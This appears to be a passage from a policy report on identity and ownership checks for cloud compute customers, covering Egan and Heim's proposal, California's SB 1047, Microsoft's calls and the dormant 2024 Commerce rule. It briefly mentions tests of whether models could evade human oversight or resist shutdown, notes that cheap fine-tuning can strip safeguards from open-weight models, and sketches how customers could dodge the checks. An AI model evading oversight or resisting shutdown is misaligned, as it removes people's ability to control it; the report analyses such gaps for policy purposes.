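Egan and Heim say that a US scheme could cover much of the market at first, because most cloud providers are in the United States. In the longer term, customers who disliked the checks could move to providers abroad, and the United States would lose both the business and the information. Egan and Heim therefore want other governments to adopt consistent rules, and they think US influence over the chip supply would help. They cite a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that the United States limit leading chips to buyers who agree to minimum standards. The conditions that sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly placed on neoclouds in November 2026 suggest that this kind of pressure can work quickly, at least on companies with no other supplier.

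Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would not capture every AI model or address every risk. They present it as one measure among several and as groundwork for safety rules that did not yet exist.

### Four roles for a cloud provider

In March 2024, Heim, Egan and six co-authors developed the idea further in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which describes four roles a provider could play for the government. As a securer, the provider protects AI models and its own infrastructure from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it preserves information that lets policymakers see who is doing what. As a verifier, it checks customers' activities, and as an enforcer, it acts against customers who break the rules.

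Separating the roles is useful because each requires different knowledge. A provider renting 10,000 GPUs to an AI developer can protect the developer's model from theft without knowing who owns the developer. To keep records, it needs the customer's name and the number of GPU-hours. To verify the customer's statement that the machines are only running a finished model, it needs some evidence of what the chips are doing. To enforce rules, it needs little more than the power to suspend the account, which AWS already has under its contract, and a rule or instruction on when to use that power.

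The co-authors were more optimistic about verification than Egan and Heim had been. They argued that providers already have most of the information they need to determine how much computing a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or inference, without reading the customer's confidential data. Providers can realistically act as verifiers only to the extent that this is true. Otherwise, they can only record what customers tell them.

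They used President Biden's executive order as a case study and saw it as a first step toward record-keeping by cloud providers, with verification and enforcement as possible additions. The order led to the Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### California's computing-cluster duties

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, came closer to becoming law than any other AI-safety scheme of the time that included customer checks. It's mostly known for the safety duties it would have placed on developers of large models, but one section covered the providers that rent computers to those developers.

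That section applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", which the bill defined as a set of machines that can train AI, are joined by data-center networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and have a combined theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The operator had to act when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model". Until 2027, this meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices, or a modified version of such a model made using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

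These are high thresholds. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when the legislature debated the bill, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to qualify. At that speed, the company that rents 10,000 GPUs for 90 days would perform at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the operator wouldn't have to check it even if those GPUs belonged to a much larger cluster. With chips two or three times as fast, the same rental would exceed 10²⁶ operations, but a data center with only those 10,000 GPUs would still be too small to count as a cluster.

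For each customer above the threshold, the operator had to obtain the customer's identity, the means and source of payment, and the email address and phone number used to verify that identity. It also had to ask for the customer's business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Each time a customer came back for more computing on the same scale, the operator had to validate the earlier information and repeat the assessment. It had to log the internet addresses and times at which the customer used or administered the machines, and be able to promptly shut down any resources training or running the customer's models.

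AWS already collects most of the contact and payment details that the bill would have required. The largest addition would have been the duty to assess customers' training plans and to repeat that assessment. The bill did not require operators to identify a customer's beneficial owners or ultimate parent. It also let them accept a company's contact details instead of information about a particular employee, which would have protected privacy but made it harder to discover who was behind an order.

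The operator didn't have to report customers routinely, but it had to keep records for seven years, two more than a bank, and give them to the state's attorney general on request. This would have helped an investigator who already suspected something, but it would not have warned anyone that a large training run was under way, which was one of the main goals of both Microsoft and Egan and Heim. An operator that broke these rules faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, both trivial amounts beside a $100 million contract. Penalties for related violations were limited to $10 million.

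Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller, more specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection would apply to the cluster duties, which used the same thresholds. California's next major law on the subject, SB 53 of 2025, places transparency duties on developers of large models but has no equivalent customer checks for cloud providers.

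### Smith's renewed call in December 2026

In a blog post and a speech in Washington on December 8, 2026, Smith again called on Congress to pass AI legislation. He wanted the government to require cloud providers to screen clients that develop AI on their infrastructure and to report potentially questionable behavior, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), which drew on Reuters.

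A Chinese summary of the post, 新浪网's *微软呼吁美国国会2027年上半年通过全面AI安全立法 建议对最危险AI能力的开发和使用设定法律限制* (2026), published by the web portal Sina, describes the measure differently. The third of the five measures it lists would have cloud providers verify the identity of the people who *use* AI models. The others are legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities, safety regulation and government evaluation of frontier models, better preparation for AI incidents, and international cooperation. The two reports differ on whether the customer is a developer or a user, which was already unclear in 2023. A law would have to settle this, because far more people use AI models through the cloud than train large ones.

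The regulatory proposal that accompanied the customer checks has changed less than one might expect. In 2023 Smith asked for a new agency to license models. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he now wants Congress to let an executive agency impose safety standards, the way the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026) reports that he also wants the government to be able to halt or delay a model's release, and that he raised the possibility of moving some of the riskiest research to government laboratories. He gave Congress a deadline of the first half of 2027.

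Smith's tone was much more urgent in 2026 than in 2023. The 2023 blueprint cited outside tests that found GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could not evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. It presented licensing as preparation for models that might be able to do either. In 2026 Smith wrote that the technology was already moving faster than society's ability to keep the public safe.

The reasons for checking cloud customers have shifted too. In the blueprint, the checks mainly supported the licenses, though they could also help enforce export controls. The News International presents the new call as part of an effort to curb harmful AI development by US rivals, at a time when lawmakers were asking whether Chinese companies could still get computing power through US clouds. Smith made the call less than three weeks after the remote-access rule took effect. The reporting duty also sounds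 broader. A provider can measure heavy computing use, but it has to judge what counts as "questionable behavior", as a bank does when it files a suspicious activity report. A provider that has promised not to read its customers' files will see only some of the behavior that might be questionable.

Smith also argued that customer checks would add a layer of protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The developer of a closed model can suspend a user who misuses it, but the developer of an open-weight model usually has no account to suspend and may never learn who the user is. Large models need powerful machines, though, which many users rent from a cloud provider. That provider may then be the only company with a continuing relationship with the user.

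However, modifying a model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. A start-up that runs 64 GPUs for 30 days would perform about 1.7 × 10²³ operations at the speed assumed above, around one six-hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold. With that much computing, it could change an open-weight model substantially, including by removing some of its safeguards. Checks meant to catch this kind of work would need a much lower threshold than those proposed by Egan and Heim or in SB 1047, and would reach many more customers. They would still miss anyone who owned enough hardware.

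| | Microsoft (2023) | Egan and Heim | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Smith's call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check | Licensed data-center operators; for sensitive uses, possibly developers and application makers | Cloud providers, perhaps also companies with their own chips | Operators of clusters of at least 10²⁰ operations per second | US cloud providers |
| Which customers | Renters of chips and users of models | Renters of chips | Renters of chips | AI developers or model users, depending on the news report |
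| Threshold | Computing at first, capabilities later; no number | Total operations, with periodic review | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, with lower limits for modified models | None reported |
| What the provider reports | Possibly, computing use that looks like a large training run | Customers that match a high-risk profile | Nothing routinely; records on request | Potentially questionable behavior |
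| Who receives it | A new AI regulator | Commerce Department | California's attorney general | US government |
| What follows | Investigation | Possible refusal of service | Possible use in an investigation; penalties for operators that don't comply | None reported |

### Microsoft's commercial interest

Microsoft is one of the world's largest cloud providers, so it has a stake in rules for the cloud. The News International points out that open-weight models create a commercial opportunity for such companies, because they spread demand for computing beyond a few major AI developers. If Congress came to regard open-weight models as too dangerous, it might restrict their release. With customer checks, lawmakers could instead leave the models available and have cloud providers monitor their customers, which would suit Microsoft well. For similar reasons, a cloud provider might prefer customer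 checks to a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies.

A different problem with the 2023 proposal is that it could leave Microsoft with fewer competitors. A data-center license would require security measures, safety systems and staff to deal with the regulator, and much of that cost would be the same for a small operator as for a large one. Microsoft already had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI when it published the blueprint. Neoclouds with a few dozen employees would find the license far more burdensome, and some might leave the market or never enter it.

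Microsoft anticipated part of this criticism. The blueprint says that operators of critical infrastructure could qualify for a license themselves instead of relying on a giant cloud company. It also says that developers should have several licensed vendors to choose from and be free to build or operate their own cloud. These are sensible commitments, but they only help if the license is affordable, and the blueprint doesn't estimate its cost.

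A better reply is that a company can't easily introduce strict checks on its own. A provider that asked every customer for ownership documents would lose business to one that opened accounts in a few minutes, and the customers it most wanted to avoid would be the first to leave. According to ABC News, Smith makes a similar point about AI developers, who he thinks can't regulate themselves effectively while competing for customers. A legal duty would remove that disadvantage by applying to everyone, including Microsoft, which would become answerable for mistakes in its own checks.

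Egan and Heim's work is also evidence against the idea that customer checks are merely a business strategy. They worked at a university and a research institute, had no cloud service to sell, and proposed a scheme with many of the same elements as Microsoft's. They weren't entirely independent, since they had read Microsoft's proposal and also wanted to protect the position of US cloud companies. But they gave their own reasons, which anyone can assess without trusting Microsoft.

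The objection is therefore more persuasive against Microsoft's licensing proposal than against its customer checks. Requiring a license for every data center that handles highly capable models could easily protect large companies from competition. Requiring identity checks on customers who rent enormous amounts of computing is much less likely to, because even a small provider would have only a few such customers and could check each one carefully. Smith's 2026 call, as reported, is directed at major US cloud providers. Leaving out small providers would spare them the cost of the checks, but customers who wanted to avoid the checks would know to use them.

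Supporting a duty in a policy paper commits a company to very little. Microsoft faced a harder test in 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule and asked for comments from the companies that would have to follow it.

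## The 2024 Commerce proposed rule and its identity checks

On January 29, 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require every US company that rents out computing power to verify its foreign customers' identities. The proposed rule is mainly about cyberattacks, and a second executive order later added AI. Reflecting this history, the identity checks have no computing threshold, so they would cover a foreign hobbyist on a free trial as well as a foreign company renting 10,000 GPUs.

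### Two executive orders, one of them revoked

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers and keep records. It also directed the department to create a power to bar foreign customers involved in cyberattacks. The department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21.

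President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued on October 30, 2023, added two duties. US providers would have to make their foreign resellers check customers too, and report foreign customers who train certain large AI models. The Commerce Department covered both orders in a single proposal and took comments until April 29, 2024. *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency, compares the checks to KYC duties in other industries.

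President Trump revoked Order 14110, the basis for the reporting duty, on January 20, 2025. The reseller duty lost most of its basis too, though perhaps not all, because the 2021 order also calls for checks on foreigners who sub-lease a provider's machines. The checks on a provider's own foreign customers, the exemption and the power to bar customers come from the 2021 order, which Trump left in place.

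The revocation didn't withdraw the proposed rule. The department could still have finalized the half based on the older order. A new executive order could restore the rest, since the older order and the revoked one both draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and the national emergency over cyberattacks that supports its use has continued since 2015.

### Who would have to check whom

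The duties apply to any "US person" that offers IaaS. A US person is an American citizen or permanent resident, an organization formed under US law, or anyone located in the United States. Everyone else is foreign. A Brazilian student in Boston is therefore a US person until they move back to São Paulo. A Delaware company is a US person even if all its staff live abroad, although a foreign beneficial owner would bring its account under the rule.

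Under the proposed rule, a US provider's foreign subsidiary is not a US provider, so a customer in Dublin who signs up with an American cloud company's Irish subsidiary might avoid the checks that would apply if they signed up with the parent. But if the subsidiary gets its capacity through an account with the parent, it looks very much like a foreign reseller, and the parent would then have to make it run the same checks. The proposal doesn't work through this case, which matters a good deal to companies that sell through local subsidiaries.

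The proposed rule covers all IaaS, including free trials, shared virtual machines and whole machines rented to one customer. The Department of Commerce read the term broadly enough to include proxy services, content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their visitors) and the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rule's definition of IaaS, since the customer of a proxy service usually doesn't run any software on it. Companies that only register website names are outside the rule because they supply no computing.

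A US reseller would count as a provider and have to check its own customers, though it could adopt the program of the provider it buys from. A foreign reseller is a foreign person that opens an account with a US provider to resell its capacity. The department would regulate foreign resellers indirectly, by telling US providers which ones they may do business with.

### From recorded details to a verified identity

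Each provider would write a customer identification program suited to its size, services and risks. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have to obtain:

- the customer's full legal name or, for a company, every name it does business under
- a street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
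- an email address and a phone number
- the internet (IP) addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account, with dates and times
- for a company, the country whose law it is formed under and the names of its beneficial owners

A provider can't complete the log of internet addresses before the account opens, because the log grows as the customer uses the service. The department presumably meant logging to be a continuing duty.

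The list omits the identification number and date of birth that banks must collect. The department left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome and wasn't necessary to establish who someone is. The list does include a log of every login, which a bank's identification rule doesn't require.

The department believed that many providers already collect this information, and AWS does collect most of it. When a hobbyist in Lisbon signs up as Ana Costa, AWS's ordinary signup process records her contact and payment details. The main gap is that it doesn't ask where she will be when she uses the machine.

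AWS has verified only that the customer's phone number and card work, and she could pass both checks under a false name. The 2024 Commerce proposed rule would require the provider to have procedures that let it "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer, the same standard that applies to banks.

The provider could form that belief using documents, other methods, or both. With documents, it might check an identity card, as AWS checks documents in India. This would show that someone named Ana Costa exists, but the applicant could be using a cousin's card. A matching selfie, which E2E Networks requires from foreign customers, links the card to the applicant. Without documents, the provider might compare the applicant's details with a credit bureau's file. A match would show that the details belong to one person, but not that the applicant is that person.

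The Department of Commerce didn't specify how rigorous a provider's identity checks must be. Each provider would choose its own documents and methods, based on its own assessment of the risks. The department asked whether it should require particular methods for everyone, and gave email and payment verification as examples. If it had required only those two, AWS could have complied with something close to its existing signup process, and the requirement to verify identity would have meant very little. The department also asked whether it would help to refer to the US government's technical guidelines on digital identity, which could have supplied a firmer standard.

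When a company opens an account, an extract from Singapore's business register can show that the company exists, but not that the person opening the account works there. The proposed rule would require further information about the people behind an account, including those who sign for it, only when the provider can't verify the company by its usual methods or doubts the customer's identity. An impostor using a real company's name could therefore pass if the provider's usual method checks only the company.

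### The foreign customer who looks American

The identity rules apply only once the provider has decided that the customer is foreign. They don't cover an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, so the obvious first move for an attacker abroad is to claim to be American.

Suppose a man in another country signs up with the address of a mail-forwarding company in Ohio, a prepaid card from a US bank and a US phone number rented online. He connects through a server in Chicago, so his IP address looks American too. Every item on the department's list points to the United States, and he has not had to forge any documents because no one has asked him for them.

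The proposed rule would require providers to "exercise reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person. It is unclear what that involves, because the Commerce Department's explanation and the text of the rule suggest different answers. The department says that providers would collect the minimum data from all customers but wouldn't have to verify the identity of Americans. But one clause of the rule would free an account from the remaining requirements once the provider verifies, by documents or other methods, that the customer and its owners are US persons.

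On the lenient reading, the provider looks at the Ohio address and the US card, finds nothing odd and opens the account, so the man avoids the entire rule. The provider doesn't have to keep a log of his connections, which would help investigators later, because the rule's text requires that log only for foreign customers.

Under a strict reading of the proposed rule, a provider must ask a foreign customer who claims to be American for proof, which he may well be unable to give. Because the provider can't distinguish him at signup from millions of honest Americans, it would have to check everyone's identity, which is considerably more than the 2021 order requires. This would inconvenience Americans and cost far more than the Commerce Department estimated.

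Even proof of identity doesn't always show whether a customer is foreign. A Brazilian student in Boston and her brother in São Paulo both hold Brazilian passports, but she is a US person and he isn't. An American passport is enough to show that its holder is a US person, wherever they live. For everyone else, the provider needs evidence of permanent residence or physical location, and location is the easiest of the three to fake online.

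A provider could do better by looking for details that don't fit together, such as an Ohio address with logins at hours when most people there are asleep, or a card that several unrelated accounts have used. Such checks would catch careless customers and some careful ones, and fraud teams already have commercial reasons to run them. The Department of Commerce seems to have known that the problem was unsolved, since it asked whether its list of data would let providers tell foreign customers from others and what they should collect if it didn't.

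I think the rule's identity checks are therefore weakest against the people they are most concerned with.

The identity checks would work better on honest foreign customers, who have no reason to hide, and on attackers who make little effort to hide. Catching these attackers would still have some value, because a false American identity takes time and money to set up, and an attacker who keeps changing servers may need many.

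### Failed checks, records and yearly certification

If a customer's identity card doesn't match her account, the provider would follow procedures it wrote in advance. These would have to cover when to refuse an account, what a customer may do during the checks, when to close an account after the checks fail, and how an honest customer can resolve the problem.

The proposed rule is oddly lenient toward unverified customers. It requires verification before an account opens, but it also lets the provider set terms for using the account while verification is pending, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. If verification fails, the provider's procedures may call for more monitoring instead of closure. The Commerce Department asked for comments on whether to allow any access before verification. Restricted accounts could be a sensible compromise for GPUs, since providers already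 withhold large quotas from new customers. They do much less to prevent cyberattacks, which may need only one small machine.

The provider would have to keep what it collected, a copy or description of any documents, the results of other checks and an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancies. It would have to keep these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, compared with five years for banks and seven under California's SB 1047. Only employees who needed the records could access them, and the provider would have to encrypt the records or protect them by similar methods. These precautions matter because a store of passport copies is an attractive target.

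After signup, customers would have to tell the provider when they added a beneficial owner, and the provider would periodically confirm that its information was still accurate.

Every provider would also certify its program to the Department of Commerce once a year. In the first certification, the provider would describe how it verifies customers and detects malicious activity and large training runs. It would also give the number of customers, list every foreign reseller, and report how many foreign customers remained unverified and the date it would cut each one off. A new provider would have to certify before serving its first foreign customer. The department could assess a provider's compliance, request an audit, and require a copy of any program to be delivered within ten days.

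AWS's published procedures contain nothing like this. The certification would give the government its first regular figures on how often identity checks fail, which would help it judge whether the checks work. But the figures would cover only customers the provider had recognized as foreign, so they would leave out the man with the Ohio address.

The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $100 million contract, that could mean $200 million. SB 1047 would have capped penalties for related violations at $10 million. Willful violations of IEEPA could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

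### Resellers abroad

A US provider could do business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification program that met the same standards. The provider would collect its resellers' written programs, certify them every year and give them to the Commerce Department on request. If the provider received evidence that a reseller had no working program, or wasn't making a good-faith effort to prevent abuse, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller hadn't fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

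This would be a large change for AWS, which now makes its customers responsible for their own end users. AWS would have to supervise another company's identity checks, possibly in a country where it has few staff and doesn't know the local ID documents.

The reseller would give the provider its written procedures but keep the customer records itself, so the provider still wouldn't learn the names of the reseller's ordinary customers. An American investigator tracing an attack through a reseller in Vietnam would be more likely to find that someone had recorded the attacker's name, but would still need to get it from the Vietnamese company. The threat of losing its American supplier might persuade the reseller to cooperate. A second reseller buying from the first would weaken the arrangement again, because the Department of Commerce describes a foreign reseller as one with an account at a US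 provider, and the second reseller's account is with the first.

### An exemption for providers that fight abuse

A provider could avoid the identification program by showing that it had an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". The provider would have to look for warning signs ("red flags" in the rule), such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity, and complaints from victims or the police. It would also have to respond to them, for example by contacting the customer, accepting only trusted payment methods, closing the account or notifying law enforcement. Its board or a senior manager would have to approve the program.

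The Secretary of Commerce would decide on each exemption after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. A provider would have a stronger case if it voluntarily cooperated with investigators or joined a group of companies that share attack data in ways that protect privacy. The Secretary of Commerce could revoke an exemption at any time.

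There is a good argument for monitoring what customers do. Their activity is often better evidence of an attack than the name on the account, and monitoring also works on attackers who pose as Americans. AWS already suspends accounts that endanger others, so a large provider would have much of a monitoring program in place.

But the exemption could let most foreign customers avoid the new identity checks. The department judged that four large providers dominate the market. If all four obtained exemptions, the checks would apply mainly to smaller companies without the staff to run a deterrence program. An exempt provider would still have to report foreign customers' large training runs, so it would need to know which customers were foreign, even though the exemption excused it from finding that out.

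### Barring customers and countries

The 2021 order also provides for "special measures" by the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could prohibit US providers from serving a particular foreign person, or set conditions on that service, if the person had shown a pattern of using US services for cyberattacks or reselling them to people who did. The Secretary could do the same for customers located in a particular country if a significant number of people there were obtaining or reselling US services for attacks.

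Before restricting a country, the Secretary would consider how many attacks came from it and whether it helped American investigators, including whether it had a legal-assistance treaty with the United States. The Secretary would also weigh the harm to legitimate business and to US providers' competitive position. The restriction would expire after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

The proposal is inconsistent about when a measure would take effect. In its explanation, the department says 30 days after publication. Under the rule's text, the Secretary imposes the measure immediately, but providers need not act for 180 days. A ban delayed by six months would hardly affect an attacker who can change servers within days, though it might do more against a reseller with an established business.

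US companies already refuse customers on sanctions lists, so barring a named person would extend a familiar practice. Barring customers across a country because of cyberattacks would be newer. Either bar would have to be based on malicious cyber activity, so the Secretary of Commerce couldn't impose one merely because a country's companies were training powerful models.

### Compared with today's checks

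In the table, "done for some" means AWS's published documents describe a check for a limited group, such as customers in India. "New" means the documents describe no equivalent check. Other providers may do more or less.

| Proposed duty | What AWS does now | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Collect name, address, email, phone and payment details | Records them at signup | Done |
| Record where the customer will use the service | Records a billing address and the data-center region | New |
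| Log internet addresses and times of access | Not part of the published signup procedure; the department believes many providers collect them | Probably done |
| Decide whether the customer is foreign | Uses the address to apply Indian rules | New |
| Verify foreign customers' identity | Checks documents in India | Done for some |
| Name and verify beneficial owners | Takes a general promise about sanctions; checks key people at some Marketplace sellers | New for renters |
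| Restrict or refuse unverified customers | Withholds access in India | Done for some |
| Keep evidence of verification | Has a legal duty to keep validated customer details in India | Done for some |
| Certify the program every year | None | New |
| Make foreign resellers run the same checks | Holds customers responsible for their end users | New |
| Bar people or countries on the Secretary's order | Must obey existing sanctions | Done for sanctions; new for cyberattacks |

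### What the department thought it would cost

The Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost them a combined $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The high cost estimate is more than 600 times the low one, so the range gives little guidance.

Much of the gap comes from uncertainty about how many resellers there are. The low estimate includes 25 main providers and no resellers. The high one adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, although the department conceded that most of them probably don't resell cloud services. About 99 percent of firms in that industry have 500 or fewer employees, but the department rejected an exemption for small companies on the grounds that attackers could use them to reach everyone else.

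The estimated number of customers is a bigger problem. The department assumed that checking a new account would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time, at a cost of $39, and that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed the check. In the low estimate, 20 firms each open 100 such accounts, or 2,000 new foreign customers a year for the whole American cloud industry. That can't be right, because anyone with a bank card can open an AWS account in minutes.

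If a single large provider opened a million foreign accounts a year, checking them at the department's rate would cost $39 million, over 100 times the low estimate for the whole industry. Automated checks should cost far less than $39 each, so the true cost might be much lower. But the department's figure for running the program covers only staff time for new accounts and leaves out the price of automated checks.

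The estimate also leaves out the foreign resellers' own costs and any business lost to foreign competitors. The department said it lacked the data to estimate the benefit of the attacks the rule would prevent. It argued that the cost of such attacks was undoubtedly high, which is probably true but doesn't show how many an identity check would stop.

### Unfinished, with no sign of a revival

The department never finalized the rule, so no provider has to follow it. It is less clear whether the department still intends to finalize it. The best evidence is the Unified Agenda, the federal government's list of rules in preparation. According to the American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), the administration posted the current edition on July 3, 2026, the first since September 2025. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers November 2025 through October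 2026.

The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, which accompanies the agenda, lists three important upcoming rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the cloud rule isn't one of them. The three rules concern AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones.

The cloud rule is also missing from a longer list, in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. The trade-law firm's survey of the agenda sorts the department's trade-related rules into short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn. Even a rule on which an agency plans no action for a year would normally appear, since the "long-term" category is meant for such rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains. But the firm may have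 left the cloud rule out because it didn't regard it as a trade matter, so the omission suggests but doesn't prove that the rule isn't on the agenda.

There is also no evidence that the Commerce Department has formally withdrawn the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not yet enacted, although the entry's summary relies on a copy from March 2025. The proposal is best described as dormant. The 2021 order still directs the department to propose identity checks, and the department could return to them, but it would probably first have to remove or replace the parts of the text that depended on Order 14110.

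The law firm's survey lists one related rule among the long-term actions, covering the risks of certain transactions involving data centers. The description is too brief to show whether the rule would include customer checks.

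## Finding out who owns or controls a customer

The customer identification program in the 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to identify the people who own or control a foreign customer company. That proposal is dormant, but since November 2026 many data-center operators have needed to know, under the remote-access rule, where the company at the top of a customer's ownership chain has its headquarters. Sanctions law has a third test, based on how much of the customer belongs to sanctioned parties. The three tests can each give a different answer for the same customer.

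### One customer, three tests

The Commerce proposed rule defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over a customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The list of beneficial owners may be short, because a company can have at most four owners with 25 percent each and may have none. But there is usually at least one person who exercises substantial control, even if it's only the managing director.

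The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, uses a 50 percent test. If sanctioned parties together own half or more of a company, directly or through other companies, US firms must treat that company as sanctioned too, even if it isn't on any list. The test considers only ownership, so a sanctioned person who runs a company but owns 49 percent of it doesn't trigger the test, although OFAC advises caution in such cases.

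For advanced chips, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses a headquarters test. It covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China, Russia and Iran. The test applies wherever the company is registered. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its head office in Hangzhou.

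The headquarters test is older than the remote-access rule. BIS (2024) already used it in an April 2024 revision of its chip rules, and in May 2026 guidance BIS reminded exporters that they needed a license to supply such companies with advanced chips. Chip exporters have therefore had to apply the test for some time, while the companies renting out the chips mostly have not.

Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent 10,000 GPUs. A Cayman Islands holding company owns all of the Singapore company. A company in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of the holding company, and a Singapore venture fund with many small investors owns the other 40 percent. The Shenzhen company's founder, an Australian citizen living in Sydney, owns 45 percent of it, a Chinese state-owned investor under US sanctions owns 40 percent, and employees own the remaining 15 percent in small stakes.

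The founder owns 45 percent of 60 percent, or 27 percent, of the Singapore company, which makes her a beneficial owner. The Singapore company's managing director, a local citizen, is also a beneficial owner because he controls it. The provider would record an Australian and a Singaporean. The sanctions test doesn't cover the customer because the state investor owns less than half of the Shenzhen company. But the customer does fall under the headquarters test because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

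Small changes in the chain affect the tests differently:

| Change to the chain | Beneficial owners | At least half owned by sanctioned parties? | Ultimate parent's headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Founder and managing director | No | China |
| State investor buys the employees' shares | Founder and managing director | Yes | China |
| Founder sells her shares to hundreds of small investors | Managing director | No | China |
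| Shenzhen company moves its head office to Singapore | Founder and managing director | No | Singapore |

OFAC counts indirect ownership by following each link of 50 percent or more down the chain. Here the links run from the state investor, which bought 55 percent of the Shenzhen company, to that company, the Cayman company and the Singapore customer. Multiplying the stakes, as a provider would to find beneficial owners, gives the investor an economic interest of only 33 percent in the customer. A provider that relied on that figure would wrongly clear the customer.

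Moving the head office is probably the easiest way to get around the headquarters test, because the owners, engineers and investors could all stay the same. If a customer moved its head office to Singapore, for example, an operator would have to judge whether the executives really work there or have only rented an office.

Conversely, a company can be American under the headquarters test but have a foreign beneficial owner. For example, a Delaware company run from California would face the identity checks in the 2024 proposal if a founder living in Shanghai owned 80 percent of it.

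### Sanctions checks on self-service accounts

Sanctions law gives every US provider a strong reason to check who owns its customers, because OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that didn't know its customer was sanctioned. But OFAC doesn't prescribe a screening procedure, so each company decides how much checking its business requires.

For self-service accounts, AWS's published documents describe only the customer's own declaration, which doesn't name any owners. If AWS compared only the Singapore company's name with the government's lists, it would find no match, even after the state investor had bought the employees' shares.

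A provider can check ownership without asking the customer. Some firms sell databases of companies that sanctioned parties are known to own, and software can compare each new account with them in seconds. AWS may well do this without customers seeing it. The check works only if the database includes the company and the customer gives the company's real name. It would fail if an employee opened the account as an individual.

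Microsoft's past screening is better documented because it failed, and in April 2023 the company agreed to pay OFAC almost $3 million over software and services that had reached sanctioned people and places between 2012 and 2019. OFAC found that the screening had missed companies that weren't on the sanctions list but were at least half owned by someone who was. It had also missed names in Chinese and Cyrillic script. In some sales through intermediaries, Microsoft didn't have complete information about the final customer.

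Microsoft reported the violations itself and improved its screening afterward, so the case is weak evidence about its current checks. Most of the problems also arose in software licensing rather than machine rental. Still, Microsoft had the money and a legal incentive to check ownership, yet it overlooked majority-owned companies for years. Providers can cheaply screen the name on every account, but this shouldn't be treated as a check of who owns the customer.

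#### The same 50 percent test for Commerce's lists

In September 2025, the Commerce Department adopted the affiliates rule, its own version of OFAC's test. Until then, restrictions on a company on the department's Entity List didn't automatically apply to its legally separate subsidiaries, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it. The rule extends the restrictions to companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List or the Military End-User List.

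According to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and ownership, the rule counts direct and indirect stakes and adds together the stakes of several listed owners. BIS also treats a significant minority stake, or shared leadership with a listed party, as a red flag that calls for more investigation. If the state investor in the Shenzhen company were on the Entity List, its 40 percent stake wouldn't trigger the restrictions, but it would be a reason to investigate further.

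The Commerce Department suspended the affiliates rule for one year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The rule was due to return automatically on November 10, 2026, so its current status depends on whether the department extended the suspension. The rule governs exports of goods, software and technology, so it applies more directly to buying servers than to renting them.

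### What a provider could check the answer against

A provider needs an independent source to verify what a customer says about its owners, but there is surprisingly little to consult for American companies.

Congress created a federal ownership register in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. Companies began filing in January 2024 with FinCEN, which runs the register and had expected more than 30 million companies to file. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to file, but they no longer had to name their American owners.

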